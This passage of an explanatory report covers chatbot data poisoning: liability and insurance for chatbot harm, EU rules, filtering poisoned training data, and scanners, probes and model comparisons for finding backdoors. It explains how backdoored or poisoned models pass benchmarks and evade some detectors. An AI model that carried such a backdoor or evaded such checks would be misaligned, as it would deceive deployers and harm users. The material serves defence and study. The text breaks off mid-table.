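If a shop's chatbot harms a customer because of a fault in the provider's model, the shop's contract with the provider largely determines who pays. Providers' standard terms typically don't guarantee that output will be accurate or suitable, and they cap the provider's liability at about what the shop paid over the previous year. A shop that pays $100 a month might therefore recover at most $1,200. Providers' promises to cover a shop's legal costs mostly apply to copyright and similar claims. The shop would also have to show that the fault was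 in the provider's model and not in its own fine-tuning data, and it usually cannot inspect the provider's training data. A large deployer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, notice of model changes and access to older versions.

US defamation suits over chatbot output have had mixed results. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown fault or damages. In August 2025 Meta settled a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. As Allmendinger and colleagues note, US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, but it is unsettled how far that protection covers text generated by a company's own model.

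A poisoned model could disparage a third party on a large scale, and the third party might not find out. If planted comments make a model favour one car maker over its rival, as in Graf and colleagues' experiments, the rival has no contract with the provider or the shop, cannot see the private conversations and cannot easily prove that they reduced its sales. A merely unfavourable comparison may not be unlawful at all. The damage is easier to see when a false claim becomes public. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Article Causes iFlytek Stock Crash* (2023) records how a fabricated article, reportedly written with a Baidu language model, spread false claims about the Chinese company iFlytek and led to a sharp fall in its share price. iFlytek and Baidu then argued publicly about who was responsible. That case did not involve poisoning, which would make the attacker another possible defendant, and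 probably the hardest to find.

### Legal duties to prevent poisoning

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which mentions data poisoning by name, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate a model's training data or pretrained components. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and education, but not ordinary shopping assistants, so the teapot shop would not have this duty. Article 15 also concerns attacks, so it does not directly cover a temp's sarcastic replies. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data used to train high-risk systems, which apply whether or not an attack caused the problem.

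The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company's deadline therefore depends on the amended timetable for its type of system. Since August 2, 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity, but the article that sets this duty does not mention poisoning.

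Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Allmendinger and colleagues list maximum fines of 6% of turnover for very large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, and £18 million or 10% of relevant revenue, whichever is greater, under Britain's online safety law. Actual penalties can be far smaller, as Scatter Lab's was, and that company was penalised for misusing personal data, not for Lee Luda's insults.

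### What insurers cover

A company's ordinary liability insurance may not cover harm caused by its chatbot. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and disparagement. Another version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Each insurer decides whether to use the exclusions, so two companies with the same chatbot may have different cover.

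Some insurers sell separate policies for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched one that covers claims against a company when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy suits a chatbot that deteriorates after a model update. A chatbot with a backdoor would be a harder case, because it could pass the initial assessment and keep behaving the same way until somebody used the trigger.

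Cyber insurance may help if an intruder broke into the company's systems and altered the training files. It is less likely to help if the company collected the poisoned data from a public web page or a shared dataset, since these policies usually require a security breach. An insurer may therefore ask for evidence of how the harmful text got in. The company can supply it only if it has kept its training data and a record of where each part came from.

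## Can poisoned data be found before training?

A company that keeps its training files can search them for harmful text before training. The usual method is toxicity filtering, in which a classifier scores every sample for toxicity and the company deletes those above a cut-off. Filtering removes much, but not all, of the openly abusive text, and it is unlikely to catch poison that contains no toxic words, such as polite but dangerous advice.

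### Why filters leak

The filters that need the least computation are blocklists. According to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), developers block known harmful websites and exclude pages that contain certain words. Blocklists are fast enough for a whole web crawl, but filtering by words can discard a lot of good text.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a filter that takes meaning into account in *Safety Pretraining*. They had a language model score 10,000 web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then trained a small classifier to reproduce the scores. They also had another language model score pages directly, and kept the higher of the two scores for each page. A harmful page gets through only if both models score it too low.

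Suppose the teapot shop has 40,000 training samples, 400 of them toxic. Its classifier catches 60% of the toxic samples (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Toxic samples | Clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 400 | 39,600 |
| Flagged and deleted | 240 | 1,980 |
| Left in the training data | 160 | 37,620 |

Only 240 of the 2,220 flagged samples are toxic, a precision of 11%, because clean samples outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1. Removing everything flagged deletes 5% of the shop's clean data and lowers the toxic share from 1% to 0.42%. If an attacker planted the 400 toxic samples to create a backdoor, the remaining 160 might well be enough, since a few dozen sufficed in the fine-tuning experiments on Llama. The classifier would need a recall above 92.5% to leave fewer than 30.

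Staff could read the flagged samples and put the clean ones back, but that wouldn't catch the 160 toxic samples the classifier missed. A second classifier with the same error rates would cut the number missed to 64 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but it would also raise the number of clean samples flagged to 3,861. The two classifiers are likely to miss many of the same samples, so the gain would be smaller.

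Real filters flag harmless documents and miss documents they should remove. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a classifier from Maini's group on Dolma 3, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to check 975 documents from the classifier's most severe class. Claude agreed on 2.7% of them and rated 61% harmless. In *DETER* (2026), a paper on keeping medical knowledge out of models, the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. The paper cites evidence that a model quickly learns a subject from the few documents that pass.

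Developers today don't necessarily check their training data for every kind of harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates, sexual content and personal data before pretraining, and lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

### How much toxicity filtering left in LLaMA-2

Cheruvu and colleagues, who had made LLaMA-2-Chat abusive by fine-tuning it on poisoned conversations, designed *Optimus* for developers with imperfect classifiers. They first measured how well filtering worked alone.

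The classifier is a safety-trained language model, so it needs no labelled examples. The program shows the model a conversation and asks whether writing the next turn would be safe. If the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5, the program labels the sample toxic. On test data that was half toxic, the classifier caught about 86% of openly abusive samples and wrongly flagged about 2% of clean ones.

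At that recall, about 1,700 of the 12,000 abusive pairs would have stayed in the training set. After filtering, the share of toxic replies to toxic inputs fell from 50.8% to 28.2%, compared with 8.8% for a model trained without poison. Filtering out roughly 86% of the poison therefore removed only about half of the toxicity it had added. For the subtler poison, filtering lowered the rate from 59.6% to 44.1%, which left about two-thirds of the added toxicity.

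Filtering with two commercial classifiers worked less well. These were OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective, in the versions available during the study. They wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of clean samples, but their recall depended heavily on the kind of toxic reply:

| Kind of toxic reply | Recall, OpenAI | Recall, Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a toxic statement | 69.5% | 84.0% |
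| Expresses prejudice about a person or group | 83.7% | 50.5% |
| Ignores signs that the user is at risk | 36.5% | 19.7% |

Replies that ignore distress are hard to catch because their wording may be harmless on its own. For example, a cheerful change of subject is dangerous only when it follows a message that hints at suicide.

### Replacing toxic replies instead of deleting them

Optimus keeps the user's message in each flagged pair and replaces the toxic reply with a safe one. The replacement is either a fixed apology or a sympathetic answer that a safety-trained model writes to fit the message. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data, then trains it further on preference pairs, each made up of the safe reply and the original toxic reply to the same message.

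This last step uses a method called direct preference optimisation. The training program adjusts the chatbot to maximise the average, over all the pairs, of

log σ( β × [ log( π(*s* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*s* | *x*) ) − log( π(*t* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*t* | *x*) ) ] )

π(*s* | *x*) is the probability that the chatbot gives the safe reply, and π₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy made before this step. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In words, the objective rises when the safe reply becomes more likely than it was in the frozen copy and the toxic reply becomes less likely.

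For a customer with a cracked lid, suppose the frozen copy gives an apology a probability of 0.001 and a sneer 0.02, and training changes these to 0.004 and 0.002. The two logarithms are 1.39 and −2.30, so the bracket is 3.69. With β at 0.3, the value used in *Optimus*, the objective for this pair rises from −0.69 to −0.29. Because σ levels off near 1, increasing the bracket much further adds little to the objective, which helps to keep the chatbot close to the frozen copy. A smaller β lets the chatbot move further from that copy. In one comparison, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 cut toxic replies from 10.9% to 7.5% but made the chatbot slightly worse at predicting ordinary replies.

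The table shows how often LLaMA-2-Chat gave toxic responses to toxic inputs when the researchers used their own classifier and replacement replies written to fit each message.

| Training | Open abuse | Subtler toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Poison, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Filtering alone | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Replacing flagged replies | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Replacing flagged replies, then preference training | 1.2% | 3.2% |

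Replacement probably works better than deletion because it gives the chatbot examples of how to answer a provocation. The clean data left after deletion was friendly small talk, which contains few such examples. Preference training mattered most with the weaker commercial classifiers. For subtler toxicity, replacement with those classifiers left rates of 13.7% to 19.5%, and preference training lowered them to between 6.8% and 9.7%.

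Cheruvu and colleagues also tried Optimus on their rerun of the 2023 attacks. DD-BART's rate of toxic replies to toxic inputs fell from 54.8% to 18.1% with the filter that Weeks and colleagues proposed in 2023, and to 0.6% with Optimus. In a backdoor attack, the toxicity rate on inputs with the trigger fell from 62.2% to 15.6% with the older filter and to 0.04% with Optimus.

Optimus takes more than three times as long as plain fine-tuning. On two Nvidia A100 processors and 22,000 samples, flagging took 0.38 hours, writing replacements took 1.25, and fine-tuning with preference training took 2.49, for a total of 4.12 hours, compared with 1.22 hours for plain fine-tuning. A small company could easily manage the extra three hours, but the added time would grow with the dataset.

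Optimus depends on its classifier recognising a fair share of whatever kind of toxicity is most common. The researchers conclude that it tolerates a classifier that misses 85% of one kind, but their own figures don't fully support this. They lowered the classifier's recall for one kind at a time. When it caught only 15% of the replies that agreed with toxic statements, the largest group, the trained chatbot was toxic 46% of the time. At a recall of 45%, the rate was still 28.3%. When they lowered recall for either of the two smaller groups, the rates stayed close to or below the unpoisoned model's 13.1%.

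The LLaMA-2 experiments used heavily poisoned data, so they don't show what happens when only a few dozen samples are poisoned and the classifier might miss them all. The scoring classifiers missed many toxic replies, so the true toxicity rates are probably higher than those in the table. An attacker can also target the program that writes the replacements. In the hardest test of such attacks, the program wrote toxic replacements for 10.5% of the altered messages, and the final toxicity rate was 17.3%. Optimus relies on the model being sound before fine-tuning, so it can't be counted on to protect against a backdoor from pretraining.

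### Measuring what a sample does to the model

Some researchers rank training samples by their effect on a model, which might catch harmful samples that are worded harmlessly. *DataShield* (2026) uses the model's activations to find samples that would weaken its safety training. It scored 10,000 samples from Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions, and removed the 20% with the highest predicted risk. Filters based on activations protected the models better than other approaches, though some models still became much less safe.

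The same data can also affect two models very differently. Fine-tuning on all of the Alpaca samples caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe one in Qwen2.5. A classifier that uses only the text would give each sample the same score for both models.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* applies this idea to emergent misalignment. It uses approximate influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example had slightly more or less weight. These estimates identified examples that increased misalignment. Such a method requires a model that has already learned from the data, so the shop would have to fine-tune a trial version, remove the worst examples and train again.

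### Checking where text came from and when it changed

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the company collected it and who supplied it. If staff find one poisoned conversation, they can use the record to find everything else from the same source, including samples that look harmless. The record also lets the company judge contributors by all their work, an approach that helped Ju and colleagues find trolls.

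A dataset hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The shop can detect later changes to its approved training file by recording the file's hash and comparing it with a new one computed just before training. Several image datasets added hashes after the study of expired domains. However, a matching hash doesn't show that the original file was clean. Hashes also change when a website harmlessly resizes a picture, so strict checking discards some good data.

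Graf and colleagues suggest treating users' comments separately from the rest of a web page, because ordinary filters score the page as a whole. A developer could strip out all comments before extracting the text, or filter them by stricter standards. If the software recognised and removed 95% of comments, the attacker would need to try 20 times as many pages, about 3.7 million instead of 186,000. But this would also remove useful discussion, especially from forums, where users write almost everything.

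Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account, which make up less than 1% of the crawl. WordPress appears on 85% of pages with comments, and the researchers' test copy accepted anonymous comments by default. Website owners could make mass posting harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments.

Comparing crawls over time could reveal recently added text. Graf and colleagues propose flagging pages where new user comments appear between one crawl and the next. The same comparison might expose a malicious Wikipedia edit that was live only when the copying program reached the article, because earlier and later copies would not contain it. But legitimate pages change constantly, a new page has no earlier copy to compare, and a planted comment that stays online for years looks like part of the page.

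Graf and colleagues did not test these three measures, so their work does not show how much poison the measures would stop or how much good text they would remove.

### Rewriting the data

Paraphrasing web pages with a language model before pretraining, which is done mainly to improve their quality, also removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues tested this by planting four kinds of text in pages that had passed the Dolma 3 filters, using between 257 and 310 pages for each kind. They split the pages into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

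| Planted text | Pages where it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A repeated question after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the trigger |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting the training text destroys poison that depends on exact characters but keeps most poison that depends on meaning. It would remove most of the gibberish used in the 250-document experiments but leave about two-thirds of the planted claims. If a harmful answer loses its trigger, it becomes easier to deal with, because testers can find it without knowing a secret phrase and safety training can work against it directly.

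Developers can also rewrite text to make it less toxic. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), models trained on the rewritten text were substantially less toxic, but their writing was slightly worse. The researchers judged writing quality mainly with automatic measures and note that more human evaluation is needed.

### Should developers remove all toxic text from pretraining data?

Removing every toxic page may make a model harder to control later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus enough 4chan text to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice, applied several ways of reducing toxicity, and scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of test prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

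| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering of this model also left it less toxic than strong steering left the clean model, and did less damage to its general predictions. In most cases the benefit peaked when the share of 4chan text was about 10% and shrank as the share rose further.

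The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has many more concepts to represent than dimensions in its activations, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. *E* is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, medical vocabulary, turning down toxicity also damages medical answers. In a tiny artificial model, a concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers that read the activations also recognised toxic text slightly but significantly better after training with 4chan text.

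Maini and colleagues found something similar for harmful requests. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights, fine-tuned them for conversation and safety, then fine-tuned them again on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training. Afterwards, a model pretrained on unfiltered web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on pages with the safest score complied with 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of mildly harmful pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why certain acts are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

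Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that models trained only on safe text were the least safe when tested with ordinary text generation straight after pretraining. The safest models trained on safe text first, with the rewritten harmful material introduced after 20% or 60% of training. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier study, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

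These results are weaker evidence against ordinary filtering than they first appear. Keeping only pages with the safest score removes far more text than a filter for moderate or worse harm. On Dolma 3, Minder and colleagues' classifier scored 22.6% of documents above the safest level, but only 4.7% as moderately harmful or worse. Li and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, which missed four-fifths of the replies that ignored distress in the *Optimus* tests, so subtler harm may not have fallen as much as the toxicity they measured. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed little toxicity in their tests, so a developer who keeps toxic text in the training data and does only ordinary fine-tuning afterward could release a more toxic model than expected.

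The best evidence for filtering concerns dangerous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing later safety measures. A model that was never trained on text about a dangerous technique can't be prompted to explain it in detail. Abuse is different because a model can compose an insult from ordinary words, and it must be able to recognize abuse to avoid it.

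In *No Safe Dose* (2026), filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data made image generators safer with almost no loss of image quality. But the models still produced some unsafe images even after the researchers removed every picture that any of their judges found suspicious, and later fine-tuning undid part of the benefit.

Many researchers now prefer to keep some harmful material and change how it is presented to the model. Minder and colleagues had a language model write short comments, based on a set of ethical principles, into about 10% of the pretraining documents, including all the documents a classifier rated harmful. Models with 3 billion weights trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than models trained on unfiltered or filtered text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI improved models more than filtering out discussion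 of misbehaving AI. It suggests combining the two methods and still removing especially harmful examples.

All of these text experiments used models with at most a few billion weights, so the best share of toxic text for a commercial model is unknown. They also concern pretraining data, whose effects later safety training can counteract. A shop that fine-tunes a finished chatbot has no later safety training unless it adds some. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 chemistry samples, compliance with plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, regardless of the pretraining data. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%. The shop should therefore remove or replace toxic replies in its own data and include some safety examples, even if its provider had good reasons to keep toxic text in pretraining.

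## Can a poisoned model be recognised before or after release?

Filters let some poison through, and many companies receive a finished model without its training data, so they have to look for poison in the model itself or in its replies. Every available method misses some kinds of poison, and several need access to the weights, which most deployers do not have.

### Why ordinary tests miss poison

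Most testing before release relies on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. A good attack barely moves the scores.

Poisoned models can score as well as clean ones on the usual open benchmarks, as Alber and colleagues showed in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the hospital behind the study, the researchers simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting 0.001% of the training tokens, or ten in every million, significantly raised the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% rise in harmful completions on prompts designed to elicit them. One likely reason the benchmarks didn't detect the harm is that they mostly consist of exam questions with one right answer, and a model can pick that answer and still write dangerous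 advice in its own words. TechSpot reports that neither careful prompting nor later instruction tuning undid the damage.

Backdoors are just as hard to detect from average benchmark scores. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Their mean accuracy over four general benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of that of matched clean models. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, moved more, by up to 10%. They fell in models with a backdoor that suppresses refusals and rose in models that had learned to turn negative. The researchers suggest watching for unusual TruthfulQA scores, but they measured each shift against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, which a company that has bought a poisoned model would not have.

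Testing for toxic replies directly works better, within limits that follow from sampling. If a model gives toxic replies at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* test prompts produce none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 prompts draw no toxic reply, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.1%. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day could still send 1,000 toxic ones. To get the limit down to ten a day, the tester would need 300,000 prompts without a single toxic reply.

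That limit assumes a perfect classifier and realistic prompts. If the classifier catches only 60% of toxic replies, the limit after 3,000 prompts is about 0.17%, or 1,700 replies a day. And if only 60 of the prompts are in a particular dialect, the test can't rule out a toxicity rate of nearly 5% for people who write that way.

For a backdoor, the calculation is useful only if the test prompts include the trigger, and a trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 33 trillion possible forms. Testers get some help because backdoors are often less exact than their makers intended. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that part of a trigger is often enough. In a model with 270 million weights, one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. When a trigger is based on meaning, related terms can work. Hughes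 and colleagues trained a model on phrases referring to one US politician, and the names of two others also activated the backdoor, in up to 97% of tests.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model. It needs the model's files but no training data, and no idea of what the trigger or the planted behaviour might be. It works in four steps:

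1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples here, and they reproduce poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, groups similar ones and keeps the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and gives each piece a score.
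4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's replies with and without them. If any candidate changes the replies enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The score in the third step is

score = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

where γ, δ and ζ are constants, and a trigger should score low on all three parts. *A* measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately, so *A* is small. *H* is the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ *p* log *p*, averaged over the next several tokens. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 6.9 when it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens. A trigger that forces one particular reply makes *H* collapse. *D* reflects how probable the model's normal reply remains once the candidate is there.

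The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger produced the same declaration of hatred every time, and the scanner caught 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger produced insecure code, which varies from one reply to the next, and the scanner caught five. It missed some models because the trigger was not in the group of recurring strings or did not rank among the top ten candidates.

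None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. With so few models, though, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). Someone who scans thousands of downloaded models, nearly all of them clean, needs a much lower upper bound.

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data and having a trigger. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran it on 18 models that inserted planted text whenever they did a certain kind of task, such as writing verse. It flagged none of them, and their scores were no higher than those of clean models. It also flagged only two of four models that did have a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near matches to its trigger, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language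 models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

Searching without the leaked text is harder. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and counted how often each one made the model misbehave. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. This measures whether a trigger stands out once it is in the pool, but a real tester would first have to think of it. Many tokens other than the trigger also scored high. One model with 8 billion weights complied with 53% of harmful requests when given a typical random token.

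To separate these tokens from triggers, the researchers measured how strongly the opposite of the planted behaviour, such as refusal, depends on the model's weights for a given input. A trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so this dependence drops. Keeping only tokens that lowered it by at least 20% removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers. Hughes and colleagues add that a model's vulnerability to so many random tokens is a warning sign, even if nobody finds a trigger.

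Existing methods mostly cannot find backdoor triggers that are situations rather than specific strings of text. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the circumstances that cause it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the weights and activations

Some researchers look for traces of poisoning in a model's weights instead of its replies, which is fast because the tester need not run the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It still worked in 10 of 12 cases where the attacker had retrained the relevant layers on clean data to hide the backdoor. However, the models were tiny, with a few hundred million weights each.

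*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Analysing a model's weights worked best on small models when testers had other models for reference. It worked less well on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Reconstructing the trigger was slower but arguably more successful. Traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models, according to the report, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. The programme also found that models learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

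A scanner's verdict can also be too vague to use. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), from Microsoft, presents a scanner that combines weight differences, a trigger search, activations and a check of the output. It labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as "suspicious". A company that rejected every model with either label would have rejected all 22.

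A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while it runs, and is often just one direction *u* in those activations. Researchers find *u* by running pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a true and a false answer to the same question, and taking the typical difference between the two sets of activations. The score for a new input is the dot product *h* · *u*, where *h* is the activations at the last token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 2024 research in which such probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, although the prompts used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who did this research, reported an AUROC above 99% in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), meaning that a randomly chosen bad case had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than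 a randomly chosen harmless one.

A probe judges one input at a time, so before release, like any other test, it misses a trigger that nobody has typed yet. It is more useful as an alarm on a live system. Results also depend on what the probe looks for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 8 billion weights whose developers had planted a harmless trigger that switches it from English to French. Probes for language still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the signal that would cause the switch was already there. When the trigger is known, detection can be much more accurate. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of prompts with and without a known trigger, using features from a sparse autoencoder, but some of the features that detected the trigger did not control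 the behaviour.

### Comparing a model with another version

A tester who has a second model for comparison can look for whatever changed, without guessing what the poison does. The rise of the toxic persona feature during fine-tuning is one example of such a change. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that comparing features, unlike ordinary testing, does not require knowing what to look for. A crosscoder builds one dictionary of features for two models together, so that features belonging to only one of them stand out. However, according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, and training on a few hundred poisoned examples would be narrow fine-tuning.

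Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make their own second model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy picks up the suspect's everyday behaviour, but not the hidden behaviour, because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. Then they run a wider set of prompts through both models and add up the gaps between them over all layers *l*:

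*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*ₗ(copy, *x*) − *h*ₗ(suspect, *x*)‖

The prompts worth reading are those with a large *s*. Prompts that are only close in subject to the trigger also score high, so a tester who knows nothing about the backdoor can use them to search for it.

The researchers tested the method on eight backdoored models, using 518 groups of prompts. In all eight, groups related to the backdoor ranked well above chance. Two of the backdoors produce toxic output. One makes the model write sexist replies to racist prompts, and the other makes it respond romantically to users who disclose that they are emotionally vulnerable. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, these two scored between 0.73 and 0.78, against 0.28 for a random order. The weakest result, 0.40 against 0.17, was for a model with a fixed string as its trigger. The method only ranks the groups, so even a clean model will have a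 top ten, and someone has to judge whether it points to a backdoor. The researchers also specified a few of the prompt groups by hand to be close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would include such prompts. A tester with a narrower collection might have no prompts close to the trigger.

Sun and colleagues compare only replies. Their method needs to query a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, but not to open either:

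1. It gives both models the same text from 141 kinds of task and measures how far their predictions for the next token differ. The probabilities of the five likeliest tokens are enough.
2. It picks the three tasks with the largest differences, since ordinary fine-tuning changes predictions too and a single pick would often be wrong.
3. For each of the three, it samples 90 replies from each model. It raises an alarm if some word or phrase that the base model never uses turns up in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies.

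The researchers poisoned 108 Llama models, each with 10 to 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones. The attack succeeded in 53 of them, meaning the planted text appeared in at least 60% of replies on the target task. The method identified the right task in 45 of those 53 and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Without the base model's replies for comparison, the search for recurring phrases wrongly flagged 28 of the 30. Access to the models' internal states did not improve the results unless the tester also had clean fine-tuned models.

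The method's biggest weakness is that it relies on a list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. It also looks for repeated wording, so it could miss a chatbot that has learned to insult people in varied ways. To catch abusive replies, someone could keep the first two steps and run a toxicity classifier over the replies in the third, although Sun and colleagues did not test that.

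### Which of these a deployer can use

The table covers the methods that give a verdict on a whole model.

| Method | Access needed | Poisoned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | 41 of 47 with a trigger | 0 of 13 |
| The same scanner, on models poisoned without a trigger | Weights | 0 of 18 | 0 of 8 |
| Scanner combining several signals | Weights | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 as backdoored, 17 of 17 as "suspicious" |
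| Comparison of replies with the base model | Queries to both models | 45 of 53 successful attacks | 1 of 30 |

If the teapot shop downloads an open model, it can use any of these methods. If it rents a model through a provider's service, as most deployers do, it cannot run Microsoft's scanner, read activations or match them. It can compare replies if it fine-tuned the model through the provider, can still query the original, and gets token probabilities from the service. Otherwise it has to rely on the provider's checks, tests with prompts, and what it sees after launch.

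### Watching live replies

Monitoring has an advantage over any test before release because real users supply the inputs. When someone types the trigger, the toxic reply passes through the company's systems, where a program can score it. Reese and colleagues recommend filtering at run time and continuous monitoring for abnormal behaviour. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues that benchmark scores cannot serve as the main safety signal.

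False alarms are the main drawback of using a classifier. Suppose one catches 70% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, roughly in line with the commercial classifiers that Cheruvu and colleagues tested. If 1,000 of a million daily replies are toxic, it would catch 700 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Toxic replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
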